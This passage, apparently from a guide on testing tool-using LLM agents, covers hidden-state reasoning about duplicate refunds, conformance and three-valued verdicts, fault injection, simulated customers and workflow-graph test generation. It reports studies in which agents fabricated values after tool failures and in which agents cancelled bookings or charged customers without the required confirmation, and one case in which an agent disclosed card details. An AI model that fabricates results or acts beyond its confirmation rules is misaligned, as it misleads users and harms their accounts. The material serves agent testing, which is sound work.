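Hughes and colleagues calculated that, with three machines, hidden events could lead from one state to at most 262,144 others. But their tests almost never had more than 1,000 possible states, and the synchronizers were slow enough to leave plenty of time for the computation.

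A tester can't practically list the possible states when the hidden value could be any string. *Testing by Dualization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of web servers that label each version of a page with an arbitrary tag. The tester can record what the server's answers imply about the tag. If the server rejects a request because the tag in the request doesn't match, the tester knows that the page has a different tag. The server must then reject the same request again until somebody changes the page. A tester could treat an unseen refund number the same way.

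Li also distinguishes two properties of a program that judges traces. The program is rejection-sound if it rejects only traces that the specification can't produce, and rejection-complete if it rejects all such traces. If the model is right, the set-of-states algorithm has both properties. But both concern only visible traces. A run that broke a rule can leave the same visible trace as one that didn't, and the algorithm must then accept both.

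### Conformance when silence counts

Testing theory has a standard definition of agreement between a system and a specification with hidden steps, called input-output conformance, or ioco. Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2016), in *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing*, write it as

i ioco s ⇔ for every σ in Straces(s), Out(i after σ) ⊆ Out(s after σ).

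Here i is the system, s is the specification, and Straces(s) is the set of traces that the specification permits. "s after σ" is the set of states the specification may be in after trace σ, allowing for hidden steps, which is the set that the algorithm above carries forward. Out is the set of all possible next outputs from any of those states. After each trace in Straces(s), every output the system could produce must be one that the specification allows.

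The outputs include silence, written δ, which means the system will produce nothing more until it receives another input. *Talking quiescence* (2012) explains that an unexpected absence of output counts as an unexpected output. In the refund model, an agent that stops while it still owes a confirmed refund therefore fails.

No tester can watch for ever, and Bonifacio and Moura point out in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) that a tester can't distinguish a slow system from one that will never answer. *Time for Quiescence* (2025) represents silence with time-outs in the model. The 30-second limit in the Dropbox tests has a similar purpose, and Hughes and colleagues note that STABILIZE resembles ioco's treatment of silence.

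ioco gives the system the benefit of the doubt, as the explanation method does. If an earlier refund may be either pending or rejected, the specification's possible outputs include a retry, because the rejected state allows one. The definition also places no limits on how the system responds to inputs that the specification leaves out, as Luthmann and colleagues note. If the refund model has no event for a customer who asks for store credit, anything the agent does after that request conforms. And since ioco covers every output the agent might produce after a trace, while one run reveals only one of them, a test can disprove conformance but a series of passes can't prove it.

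### A second refund request

In the shop example, suppose the agent has verified the customer, read the $40 price, seen a refunded total of $0 and got the customer's confirmation. It requests the refund and the tool returns "accepted". Later it checks the refunded total, which is still $0, and calls issue_refund again. The tool accepts that request too, and no rejection notice has arrived.

The model permits a retry only after a rejection, so the possible refund states change as follows:

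| Event | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|
| issue_refund for $40, "accepted" | pending |
| any hidden events | pending, paid, rejected |
| get_refunded_total returns $0 | pending, rejected |
| any hidden events | pending, paid, rejected |
| issue_refund for $40, "accepted" | pending |
| any hidden events | pending, paid, rejected |

The algorithm rules out "paid" when the total reads $0, but immediately adds it back because the provider may pay just after the agent looks. Only "rejected" satisfies the precondition for the second request, so the algorithm then drops "pending" and "paid". The retry makes the refund pending again.

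The tester then reads the final total. If it is $80, the run fails because none of the remaining states fits. If it is $40, the run passes because the provider could have rejected the first request before the retry and paid the second. If it is $0, the run also passes because the provider could have rejected the first request and either rejected the second or not yet dealt with it.

In either case, the agent may still have broken the rule. It may have made the second request while the first was still pending, and the provider may then have paid one and rejected the other as a duplicate. The customer would have received the correct $40 only because the provider caught the duplicate.

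The evidence precondition is not met in any of the three cases, because a complete trace would include any rejection notice the agent had received, and this one has none. The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also read only messages, tool calls and tool results, and some of their rules compare a call with data from earlier in the trace. They cannot check rules about the meaning of free text. A program can find a rejection notice in a standard format, but it may need help deciding whether a reply such as "fine, whatever" confirms a $40 refund.

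### Three verdicts

The tester needs a second, looser model to find out whether a violation was possible. This model describes what the backend can do even when the agent breaks a rule. In it, the tool accepts every request, and the provider may pay or reject each request once. A possible history is any sequence of hidden events that fits this model and the trace.

At the end, each of the two requests is pending, paid or rejected, and the retry either met its state precondition or did not. Twelve combinations are possible before the tester reads the final total. If the retry was allowed, the first request must have been rejected, which leaves three possibilities for the second. If it was not allowed, all nine pairs of statuses are possible. The final total then divides them:

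| Final total | Combinations with an allowed retry | Combinations with a forbidden retry | Pass if some history is valid | Pass only if every history is valid | Three verdicts | Evidence precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | not met |
| $40 | 1 | 4 | pass | fail | undecided | not met |
| $0 | 2 | 4 | pass | fail | undecided | not met |

Waiting until no request is pending would rule out some combinations, but it wouldn't settle the $40 or $0 cases. A rejected first request and a paid second one could follow from either an allowed or a forbidden retry, depending on when the rejection happened. A copy of the final records would therefore also need to include the time of the rejection. Waiting is still useful because a total of $40 may become $80 when the provider pays the other request.

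Passing a run whenever at least one possible history is valid avoids wrongly failing agents, but it also lets agents pass by gambling on events they can't see. Requiring every possible history to be valid fails those agents, but it fails careful ones too. For example, suppose the model includes refund requests from other sessions, which the agent's tools can't show. Every first refund is then a duplicate in some possible history, so every agent that issued a refund would fail.

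A third verdict, undecided, avoids both errors. The state precondition passes if it held in every possible history, fails if it held in none, and is undecided otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdicts "true", "false" and "?" in this way for a monitor with partial observations. In practical testing, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, similarly defines an "inconclusive" verdict for results that justify neither a pass nor a fail.

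It can also happen that no history allowed by the looser model fits the observations. For example, two $40 requests can't produce a refunded total of $120 if the provider pays each request at most once. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) has a separate verdict for observations that contradict the assumptions. In the refund test, this verdict would mean that the tester's description of the backend is wrong or that the backend has a fault, and it should not count against the agent until somebody has investigated.

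Testers should report undecided runs separately. If 70 of 100 runs pass, 10 fail and 20 are undecided, between 10% and 30% broke the rule. Reporting 10% would count every undecided run as a pass. Testers should also give each of the two preconditions its own verdict. In the $40 case, the agent fails on evidence, and the only undecided question is whether a refund was pending when it retried.

Some testers may prefer to compute the probability that a run obeyed a rule. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* describes earlier work by Stoller and colleagues, who did this by filling gaps in traces with a statistical model of the program.

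In that 2026 paper, the gaps came from sampling, which reduced monitoring overhead. For the refund, suppose that when the agent retries, there is a 30% chance that the provider has rejected the first request and a 70% chance that it is still pending, and that the provider pays 90% of pending requests, independently of each other. The probability that the retry was allowed and the total is $40 is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it was forbidden and the total is $40 is 0.7 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.126. Given a final total of $40, the chance that the retry was forbidden is 0.126 / 0.396, or about 32%.

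Over many runs, such figures can help estimate how often agents break the rule. They don't establish whether an agent broke it in a particular run, and they require rates that a tester who can't see the provider's records may not have.

### Why each hidden event weakens the test

If a tester adds a hidden event to the model and changes nothing else, the set of possible states at each step of a run still includes every state it included before, and may include new ones. Every run that passed before therefore still passes, and some that failed may now pass.

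For example, shop employees might occasionally send a customer a $40 goodwill payment that counts towards the refunded total. If the model includes this event, a final total of $80 could mean that the provider rejected the first request and paid the second, and that an employee added $40. The clearest failure in the example then becomes a pass, or "undecided" if the test uses three verdicts.

Delayed records have a similar effect. If get_refunded_total can lag behind the provider, the first refund may already have been paid when the tool returns $0, and the actual total may be $80 when the final reading is $40.

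Leaving out a real hidden event also causes errors, but they are easier to notice because the test fails a correct run and somebody investigates. The tester then corrects the model, as Hughes and colleagues did with identical writes. An unnecessary hidden event lets incorrect runs pass, and nobody has a reason to investigate those. It is therefore safer to start with few hidden events and add one only when logs, documentation or a failed test show that it occurs. The tester can also limit an event, for instance by allowing at most one goodwill payment per order and only when an employee's name is on it.

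### Asking for the status before the retry

An extra observation has the opposite effect, because it removes states. Suppose the shop adds a tool that returns the status of the latest refund request, and somebody calls it between the $0 reading and the retry:

- "Rejected" settles the matter in the agent's favour, since a rejected request stays rejected. The retry meets its state precondition in every possible history.
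- "Paid" settles it against the agent. The retry is forbidden in every possible history.
- "Pending" leaves some doubt, because the provider may reject the request after the query and before the retry. The verdict is a definite fail only if nothing can happen in between, or if the provider's log shows that nothing did.

If the tester makes the query privately, the answer helps the tester judge the state precondition but gives the agent no new evidence. If the agent makes the query, an answer of "rejected" counts as the same evidence as a rejection notice, and the tester should add it to the evidence precondition as an alternative. An agent that sees "pending" and retries anyway has failed that precondition, whatever the provider did next.

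*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a check of this kind to an agent's tool calls. In the paper's simulation, a tool could time out after the server had done the work, and a later read could return old data. After an unclear result, a program checked whether the action had taken effect. The check could return true, false or unknown, and the program retried only if it returned false.

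At the highest fault rates, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% without the check to 20% with it in a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in an invoice task. Each figure comes from 25 runs with a model from Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite line. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompt for the unprotected agent told it to retry without checking. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't prevent errors if it reads outdated records.

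Their program also attached an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the server recognise repeats and carry out the request only once. If issue_refund used such keys, repeating a request would leave the first refund pending and not create a second. The tester would have to change the model to reflect this, and a total of $80 would then be evidence of either a fault in the shop's software or a new key on the second request.

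### From synchronizers to agents

The set-of-states algorithm works for agents without change, because it needs only a trace and a list of hidden events with their preconditions and effects. Testers still need to let the system settle, and an unexplained run may still be evidence against the model.

The 30-second limit is too short for some systems. A payment provider, for example, may take days to reject a refund. In a simulation, the tester can move the clock forward or make the provider decide at once, but in a live system the tester has to record a provisional verdict and read the total again later. The agent may also act after the backend has settled, so the test has to wait until the backend has settled and the agent has finished.

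Faults are also harder to trace in an agent test, because the hidden part usually belongs to somebody else. In the Dropbox tests, the hidden part was the system under test, so an unexplained run pointed to a fault in the synchronizer or in the tester's model of it. In an agent test, a total of $80 could mean that the agent retried too early, or that the provider correctly rejected the first request and then paid the second one twice. The looser model assumes that the provider never pays a request twice, and the tester should check that assumption before blaming the agent.

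A synchronizer test compares exact strings, but a language model or a person must translate a customer's message into an event such as "confirmed" before the algorithm can use it. Either may make a mistake, and a single wrong event can empty the set of possible states and fail a good run. When a message is ambiguous, the tester can keep both readings as separate possible states, though this weakens the verdict just as a hidden event does.

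The number of possible states can also grow quickly. Hughes and colleagues tested a single file and expected exponential growth with more files. Ten orders with four refund states each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. They suggest representing such a set as a product of smaller sets. For the shop, that means one list of at most four states for each order. This loses no information as long as the orders are independent. If a rule links them, such as a daily limit on refunds, separate lists may include combinations that couldn't have occurred. The test still won't fail any more correct runs, but it may miss some violations.

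Hughes and colleagues could also create the situations they wanted to test. They chose every read and write, and to trigger a fault that needed two changes within the same second, they could program a write to happen as soon as a file arrived. Someone testing an agent can delay the provider's answer and have the customer complain, but the agent decides whether to request a second refund.

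## Steering the agent into the states to be tested

To find out whether the refund agent asks twice while a refund is pending, the tester needs a run with a pending refund and an impatient customer. The tester can create these conditions only through the initial records, the customer's messages and the tools' responses.

### Loading a state or walking to it

In finite-state testing, a transfer sequence is a series of inputs that takes a machine from its current state to the one the tester wants. For ordinary software with a known model, a shortest-path search finds a sequence that should work every time. For an agent, the inputs are messages, and each step also depends on the agent's response. If the agent takes each expected step 90% of the time, a five-step sequence reaches its target in about 59% of runs (0.9⁵).

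The tester can improve on this by choosing each message after seeing the agent's last step. If the agent asks for the order number again, for example, the customer can repeat it before going on to confirm the refund. Given estimates of how the agent responds, the best message in each state is the one that attains the maximum in

V(s) = maxₘ Σ P(s′ | s, m) V(s′),

where m is a message, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the highest achievable probability of reaching the target from s. V is 1 at the target and 0 wherever a run has ended without reaching it.

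Runs that never reach the target state should be left out of the failure rate, not counted as passes. If 59 of 100 runs reach the pending state and the agent makes a second request in 12 of them, its failure rate in that state is 12/59, or about 20%.

Testers can instead load prepared records and start from there. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten ordinary applications, including LibreOffice, Blender and several games. A language-model agent tested the applications by clicking and typing. Each of the 61 tasks involved a function that takes a user many steps to reach. Working from the opening screen, the agent reached the required state in 7.8% of trials and completed no task. When a checkpoint (a file that restores a saved state) replaced the first part of the work, the agent started correctly in 36.6% of trials and completed 10.4%, using 60% fewer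 tokens.

The 36.6% is low because a language model had to write each checkpoint from the application's source code, and most attempts failed. Replaying a finished checkpoint was much more reliable. Over 1,361 replays of 112 checkpoints, 98.9% gave the original verdict, and the median replay took under half a second.

A loaded state can also be subtly wrong. Peng and colleagues altered 80 screenshots without changing any recorded state field, so a check of those fields would have passed them all. A language model given the images rejected 77. In the shop, a loaded order might lack its payment record, so the tester should read the loaded state back through the agent's own tools before starting the test.

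An agent's state includes its history as well as the records. Suppose the tester loads a pending $40 refund into the records and opens a new conversation. The agent has never seen that request and can't look it up, so a second request would only reveal the gap in the tool set described earlier. To test whether the agent repeats its own request, the tester has to put the first request into the agent's context.

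One way to steer the agent into a state is to load a transcript along with the records. A transcript from an earlier run of the same agent is best, since a handwritten one may contain calls the agent would never make, and those may influence what it does next. Recorded transcripts go out of date when the prompt, the tools or the language model changes. They may also lack reasoning that the model's supplier doesn't release.

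Loading can create states that a correct agent would never reach, such as two pending refunds for one order. These states are useful for testing how an agent handles someone else's mistake, but they don't show how often the agent would reach them by itself. As a compromise, the tester can load the records, let the agent work through the conversation, and save the transcript when it reaches the target state. The tester can then repeat the last few steps many times from the saved point, and make some complete runs to check that the results agree.

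### Turning abstract steps into messages

A path through the model contains steps such as "customer confirms order and amount", which someone has to turn into sentences. A language model can do this with little effort, whether the path comes from a handwritten model or from a graph mined from recorded conversations, but it sometimes changes the task.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, built a generator called StateGen that begins with the calls and writes the request last. It tests language models that write programs, not agents that chat, but it faces the same translation problem. It works as follows:

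1. A state machine lists the calls that are valid in the current state.
2. The generator looks at pairs of calls in which the second uses something the first created or changed. It prefers a call that forms a new pair. If there is none, it picks at random, with weights of 1/(ν + ε), where ν is the number of times the pair has occurred and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. After five calls, and sometimes an added if-else branch, StateGen runs the program and records the results as the expected outcome.
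4. One language model describes the program in ordinary language. A second accepts the description, asks for changes or declares the job impossible, for up to three rounds.

Huang and colleagues then read all 180 descriptions and rejected 27, or 15%, because they were ambiguous or unnatural, or because they gave away values they should only have named. Two language models had already checked these descriptions, so a tester who skips the human review should expect some failures to come from bad instructions.

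The final set had 120 tests. GPT-4.1, the best of the five models tested (all from 2025 or earlier), passed 56%. In the text-to-speech tasks, 52% to 83% of each model's errors came from programs that ran normally but produced the wrong result, such as a phone call in the wrong voice, so checking only for crashes would have missed them.

Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to agents in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*. They generated 747 tests for 88 operations in three business applications. For each test, they sent a set of input values directly to the application to get the correct result, and had a language model turn the same values into a user's request. The agent received this request and had to choose among similar tools.

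They sorted the errors into four groups:

- **Choosing the tool:** the agent calls the wrong tool or keeps calling the same one.
- **Filling in the inputs:** a parameter is missing or invented, or has the wrong type or value.
- **Reading the output:** the agent can't interpret the result, or the result is too long for the language model.
- **Running the tool:** access is denied or the server fails.

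Input errors were the most common. On the 629 tests with the most accurate requests, an agent built on Mistral-Large sent a wrong value in 18% of tests and a wrong type in 20%. An agent built on Llama 3.1 405B did so in 44% and 45%. Some of these errors were as small as sending "priority" instead of "Priority".

Errors were also more common when requests sounded more natural. A language model rated each request's fluency from 1 to 5. Among requests with an accuracy rating of at least 4, the share of tests without errors fell from 92% at a fluency of 2 to 65% at a fluency of 5. Stilted requests list every parameter by name, so the agent has less to infer. But some of the extra errors may come from the translator, because an accuracy rating of 4 still allows small mistakes in the request and the more fluent of the two translators was also the less accurate. Both agents ran on models from 2024,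 so the difference between these rates matters more here than the rates themselves.

### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

A single translated request is enough for a one-step test, but a conversation needs a simulated customer to answer the agent's questions. The simulator's mistakes can make a correct agent fail or a faulty one pass. If the customer names the wrong order, an agent that correctly refunds that order will fail the database comparison. If the customer gives the code, the order and a confirmation in the first message, an agent that never asks for confirmation will pass.

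*UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent while changing only the simulated user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Its pass rate was 52 points lower in runs where the user departed from the assigned goal, but only 4 points lower where the user revealed information too early, the most common mistake. A normal-looking score is therefore no evidence that the user followed the instructions. In one successful run, the user claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did.

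Estimates of how often simulated users make errors vary widely. In a study by Shi and colleagues, human annotators found critical errors, meaning errors that could make even a correct agent fail, in 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports 4 incorrect answers among 312, but it counts individual replies, and one conversation can have several. In *J-tau* (2026), a similar Japanese benchmark, the simulator the researchers adopted made a critical error in 23.9% of conversations with one of the agents. A language model judged those conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

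Suppose that an agent would succeed in 80% of runs with a perfect customer, that every critical error causes a failure, and that these errors are equally likely in easy and hard runs. The measured success rate would be about 78% with the error rate that Shi and colleagues found, and about 61% with the rate in *J-tau*.

Dropping the contaminated runs is only a partial remedy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found that simulated users typically depart from their instructions late in a conversation, so dropping those runs mostly removes long and probably difficult ones. Real people make mistakes too. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the success rate with human users rose from 61% to 75% after removing failures blamed on the user or the test environment. The tester can mark contaminated runs as undecided on task completion and still check the agent's evidence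 preconditions, which depend only on what the agent saw. For example, an agent that refunds an order without looking it up has broken a rule even if the customer named the wrong order.

Agents also make different errors with simulated users than with human users. *Lost in Simulation* found missing or incorrect information in the agent's replies in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with human users, depending on the group.

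A fixed script avoids these mistakes, but it can't answer an unexpected question. A mixed design seems best for testing a particular state. In this design, a program chooses the next abstract step and supplies the facts, and a language model only words the message. The program can then check that the message contains the right order number and amount, and nothing the customer should still be withholding.

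### Timeouts and errors as transitions

Tools fail in normal use, so the model needs transitions for failed calls. For a first refund request they might look like this:

| What the agent receives | What happened in the shop | Refund status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "accepted" | the shop filed the request | pending |
| "too many requests" | the shop refused before doing anything | none |
| timeout | the shop may or may not have filed the request | pending or none |
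| unreadable reply | the shop may or may not have filed the request | pending or none |

After a timeout, the agent can't use get_refunded_total to find out what happened, because the tool returns $0 in both states. A second request should therefore count as a retry and require a rejection notice, or a status lookup if the shop adds one. Without either, a careful agent can only tell the customer that the outcome is unknown and pass the case to a person. The model must allow that ending, or the test will fail careful agents.

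The harness can create a timeout by stopping the call before it reaches the shop, or by letting the call run and replacing the shop's answer with a timeout. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, but only the second method leaves a pending refund.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. They grouped these by the parts of the decision process:

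| Group | What changes | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | typing errors in the request; reworded requests and tool descriptions | under 5 points |
| Action | extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | misleading names, or misleading claims about cost and speed | about 40 points |
| Transition | the first call returns a timeout, a server or access error, a rate limit, malformed data or a rejected parameter | about 30 points |

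Larger models weren't reliably better. Under transition faults, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public, lost 28. All the other models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so current frontier models may do much better.

The scoring of the transition faults also does not suit refunds. After the error, a model gets full credit for making the correct call again and none for giving up. This is sensible for a weather lookup, but an agent that immediately repeats a timed-out refund may pay the customer twice.

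### Agents that invent an answer after a fault

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into agents' tool calls, let the agents continue, and examined their final answers. The 30 multi-step tasks used real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. The harness introduced one of nine faults at the first call that matched a chosen target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry. The other six faults were permanent, but every task had another route to the answer.

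Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults:

| Language model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

"Fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a tester who reported only the share of correct answers would miss most of the difference between them.

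The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, with no sign that anything was missing, 38.3% ended in a fabrication. In one such run, the agent added up half the rows and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling the agent never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not help with partial data.

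Two language-model judges agreed more often when they checked final answers than when they classified behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues first asked the judges to sort 216 runs into behaviour categories such as "retry loop" or "fabrication". The judges agreed on 67% of runs (kappa 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). When the judges instead compared each final answer with the known correct one and chose among three outcomes, they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91). Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, but categories on which they differ in a third of cases can't support fine comparisons between agents.

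An injected fault doesn't always take effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs, the agent never made the targeted call. The partial-data fault reached its target in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. That left 223 runs with partial data. The reported rates include the runs where the fault had no effect. If every fabrication came from the 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%, not 38.3%. A harness should log whether each fault occurred and whether it changed the result.

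### One refund test in concrete form

Take this path from the shop's model: the agent requests a refund, the outcome is unknown, and the customer asks for another attempt. The tester could set it up as follows:

| Part of the test | Concrete form |
|---|---|
| Starting records | order 881 belongs to Ana, costs $40 and has no earlier refund; Ana's code is 4471 |
| Customer, opening | asks for a refund on order 881; gives the code only when the agent asks for it |
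| Customer, confirmation | says yes only after the agent has named the order and the amount |
| Injected fault | the harness lets the first issue_refund call run, discards "accepted" and returns "request timed out" |
| Customer, after the agent's next reply | "Please try again if it didn't go through." |
| Payment provider | leaves every request pending until the conversation ends, then pays them all |

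The run fails if the agent calls issue_refund again or tells Ana that the refund definitely succeeded or definitely failed. It passes if the agent meets its other preconditions, makes one request and explains that the outcome is unknown. If the agent never calls issue_refund, the fault never occurs, so the tester should record that the run missed its target and judge the earlier steps separately.

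With this provider setting, two requests always produce a total of $80, so a total of $40 rules out a forbidden retry, which it didn't in the earlier example.

The tester should also run an otherwise identical version of this test in which the harness stops the first call before it reaches the shop. The agent receives the same timeout, so it should retry just as often. But here a retry produces a correct total of $40, so an oracle that only compares databases would pass it. The missing rejection notice shows the fault in both versions.

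### Shortening a test that fails only sometimes

Failing tests are often longer than they need to be. A failing refund test, for example, may include an address change, a question about delivery and an error from a second tool, even if none of these is needed to reproduce the failure. Testers usually shorten a test by removing one part at a time and rerunning it. If the test still fails, they leave that part out, and they continue until they can't remove anything else. They can remove records, messages and injected faults, but not the agent's own calls. After each removal, the script must still make sense in the model, so they can't remove the message in which the customer gives a code if the test depends on a refund.

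With an agent, one rerun isn't enough. If a shortened test still fails 30% of the time, a single run will miss the failure 70% of the time, but all ten of ten runs will miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

If the tester accepts any shortened test that fails at least once in twenty runs, as Hughes and colleagues did, they can gradually end up with a rare failure in place of a frequent one. A test that fails only 2% of the time has a 33% chance of being accepted, and a tester who tries dozens of removals will probably accept such a test.

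A stricter rule is to keep a removal only if at least four of twenty runs fail. A test with a 30% failure rate meets this standard 89% of the time, and one with a 2% rate less than 0.1% of the time. The tester can stop early after four failures, or after 17 passes, because four failures are then no longer possible. Only the original failure should count, for example a second refund request without a rejection notice. Otherwise, shortening a test for a double refund may produce a test for a different failure, such as a misspelled name.

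Starting from a saved transcript can greatly reduce the number of reruns needed for each removal. Suppose the agent reaches the decisive point in 40% of runs and makes the mistake in half of those, so it fails in 20% of runs. Starting from a transcript saved just before the mistake might raise the failure rate to about 50%. The shortened test still has to fail when run from the beginning. Checking this takes new runs, because the earlier runs were used to select the test and will tend to overstate how often it fails.

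## Learning a model from the agent's own behaviour

To steer an agent into a chosen state, testers need a model that includes that state, and someone has to write the model. Testers who have only a chat window may lack both a model and a list of the agent's tools. But with enough chats, they can build a model of what the agent usually does and use it to plan further tests.

### Exploring an agent through its chat window

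Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, automate this with a program called AgentEval. The program can start a new session with the agent, send messages and read the replies, but it has no other access. It works as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer in 12 exploratory sessions of at most six turns each. In the first session it asks what the agent can do. In the next two it takes an ordinary request through to the end, and in the fourth it repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. For the other eight, it reads the earlier sessions and picks something they haven't covered.
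2. A language model labels each turn with a user action and an agent activity. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same activity label.
3. A program turns the labels into a graph. Each activity becomes a node, and an arrow joins two activities if one came directly after the other in some session. The arrow carries a count and the user actions that occurred at that point.
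4. A language model goes through the nodes and writes up to 50 boundary tests. A boundary is a point where a correct agent must check something before it continues, such as the customer's identity. Each test follows an observed path to a node and changes one user action there. The language model also writes up to 50 functional tests, which replay successful requests from the transcripts and don't use the graph.
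5. A language model plays the customer in each test and adapts its messages to the agent's replies. A separate language-model judge reads only the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

In one session with the airline agent from τ³-bench, the simulated customer gives a user ID and asks to cancel a booking. The agent lists three bookings and asks which one to cancel and why. The customer chooses one and says their plans have changed. The agent replies that this booking is eligible, asks for confirmation, and reports the cancellation only after the customer says yes. In another session, the agent refuses to cancel an ineligible booking and explains the policy.

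The graph then has a node for the confirmation request, an arrow from it to the completed cancellation, and a separate branch for the refusal. A tester can derive two boundary tests from it. In one, the customer says yes before the agent has asked for confirmation. In the other, the customer insists on the cancellation after the agent has refused it. A correct agent should cancel nothing in either test.

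### Paths that nobody observed

AgentEval's graph is a directly-follows graph, a standard tool in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs. Van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery* adds a start node ▶ and an end node ■ to every session. If F is the set of arrows, the graph permits every sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for which (▶, a₁), each (aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) and (aₙ, ■) are in F. Only neighbouring pairs are checked, so a permitted sequence can combine pieces of different sessions.

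Suppose the tester has three sessions with the shop's refund agent:

| Session | Agent's activities in order |
|---|---|
| 1. Refund | ask for code → show order → ask for confirmation → report refund |
| 2. Change of address | ask for code → ask for confirmation → report new address |
| 3. Refund, after the customer corrects the order number | ask for code → show order → ask for confirmation → show order → ask for confirmation → report refund |

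Session 2 adds an arrow from "ask for code" to "ask for confirmation", and sessions 1 and 3 add one from "ask for confirmation" to "report refund". The graph therefore allows an agent to ask for the code, ask for confirmation and report a refund without showing the order, although no session followed that path. Session 3 also creates a loop between showing the order and asking for confirmation, so the graph allows infinitely many sequences.

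The counts on the arrows don't solve the problem. Suppose we replaced sessions 1 and 2 with one session in which the agent showed the order before changing the address, and another in which it reported a refund without showing the order. Every arrow and count would stay the same. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) gives a general analysis of which differences between processes cannot be recovered from such counts.

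A path in the graph that was never observed is worth testing. For example, the tester can try to lead the agent from the code straight to a refund. But the tester should not use the graph to judge whether the agent behaved correctly, because an oracle that accepted every path in it would pass an agent that skipped the order.

More specific labels, such as "ask to confirm refund" and "ask to confirm address", would remove this path because the two kinds of session would no longer share a node at that point. But the loop would remain, and each extra label spreads the same few sessions over more nodes. A more expressive type of model can also help. Van der Aalst gives a log of 16 cases that follow three different sequences. The log's directly-follows graph permits infinitely many sequences, while a Petri net, which can represent steps that occur in either order, permits exactly those three.

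Deleting rare arrows to simplify a large graph can mislead testers, as van der Aalst shows in *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (2019). He simulated 10,000 cases in which a confirmation always followed a request, sometimes after other steps. One commercial tool's simplified graph showed the confirmation following the request only 2,530 times. He also expects unusual cases to cause most compliance problems, so a tester looking for faults has good reason to keep arrows that occurred only once.

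### What AgentEval found

Lin and colleagues ran AgentEval on the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents from τ³-bench, all built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but did not use the benchmark's tasks or scoring. They repeated the experiment five times. Genesys, a customer-service software company that employs two of the researchers, paid for part of the work.

AgentEval was scored using an auditor, another language model that could see each agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. The auditor rejected invalid tests, grouped tests that targeted the same boundary, and checked the judge's verdicts. A tester with only a chat window would have no such auditor and couldn't observe which tests were valid or which boundaries they covered, a limitation that *AdaT²* (2026) points out for a related method.

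The functional tests covered from 72% of documented behaviours for the banking agent to 95% for the airline and retail agents. The boundary tests covered an average of 38.8 distinct boundaries for the telecom agent and 46.0 for the airline agent, with the other two in between. A full round of either kind of test, including exploration, took less than two hours on average.

Some of the faults were serious. When a customer asked the airline agent to cancel an $8,872 booking, the agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message, which came too late. The banking agent was given the wrong details for a replacement debit card and replied with the correct last digits of the card number, expiry date and security code. A telecom customer requested 2 GB of extra data and asked the price, and the agent added the data and charged $4.00 before answering,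 although its policy requires it to confirm the price first.

According to the auditor, the judge wrongly failed 3% to 7% of the correct boundary runs, depending on the agent. This probably understates the false alarms. Lin and colleagues checked by hand every run in which both the judge and the auditor had found a fault, and confirmed the fault in 43 of 69 functional runs and 43 of 81 boundary runs. If the other 38 boundary runs were false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate for boundary tests would be about 9%, by a rough calculation from the published rates. That is roughly double the auditor's figure. Only a little over a third of the judge's "fail" verdicts on valid boundary tests would then point to a real fault, so a person has to read the failed runs before reporting them.

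The researchers chose the auditor because it agreed well with a human expert on which documented behaviours 26 airline tests covered. That comparison did not test how well it judged runs, and the counts of distinct boundaries also depend on how it grouped the tests.

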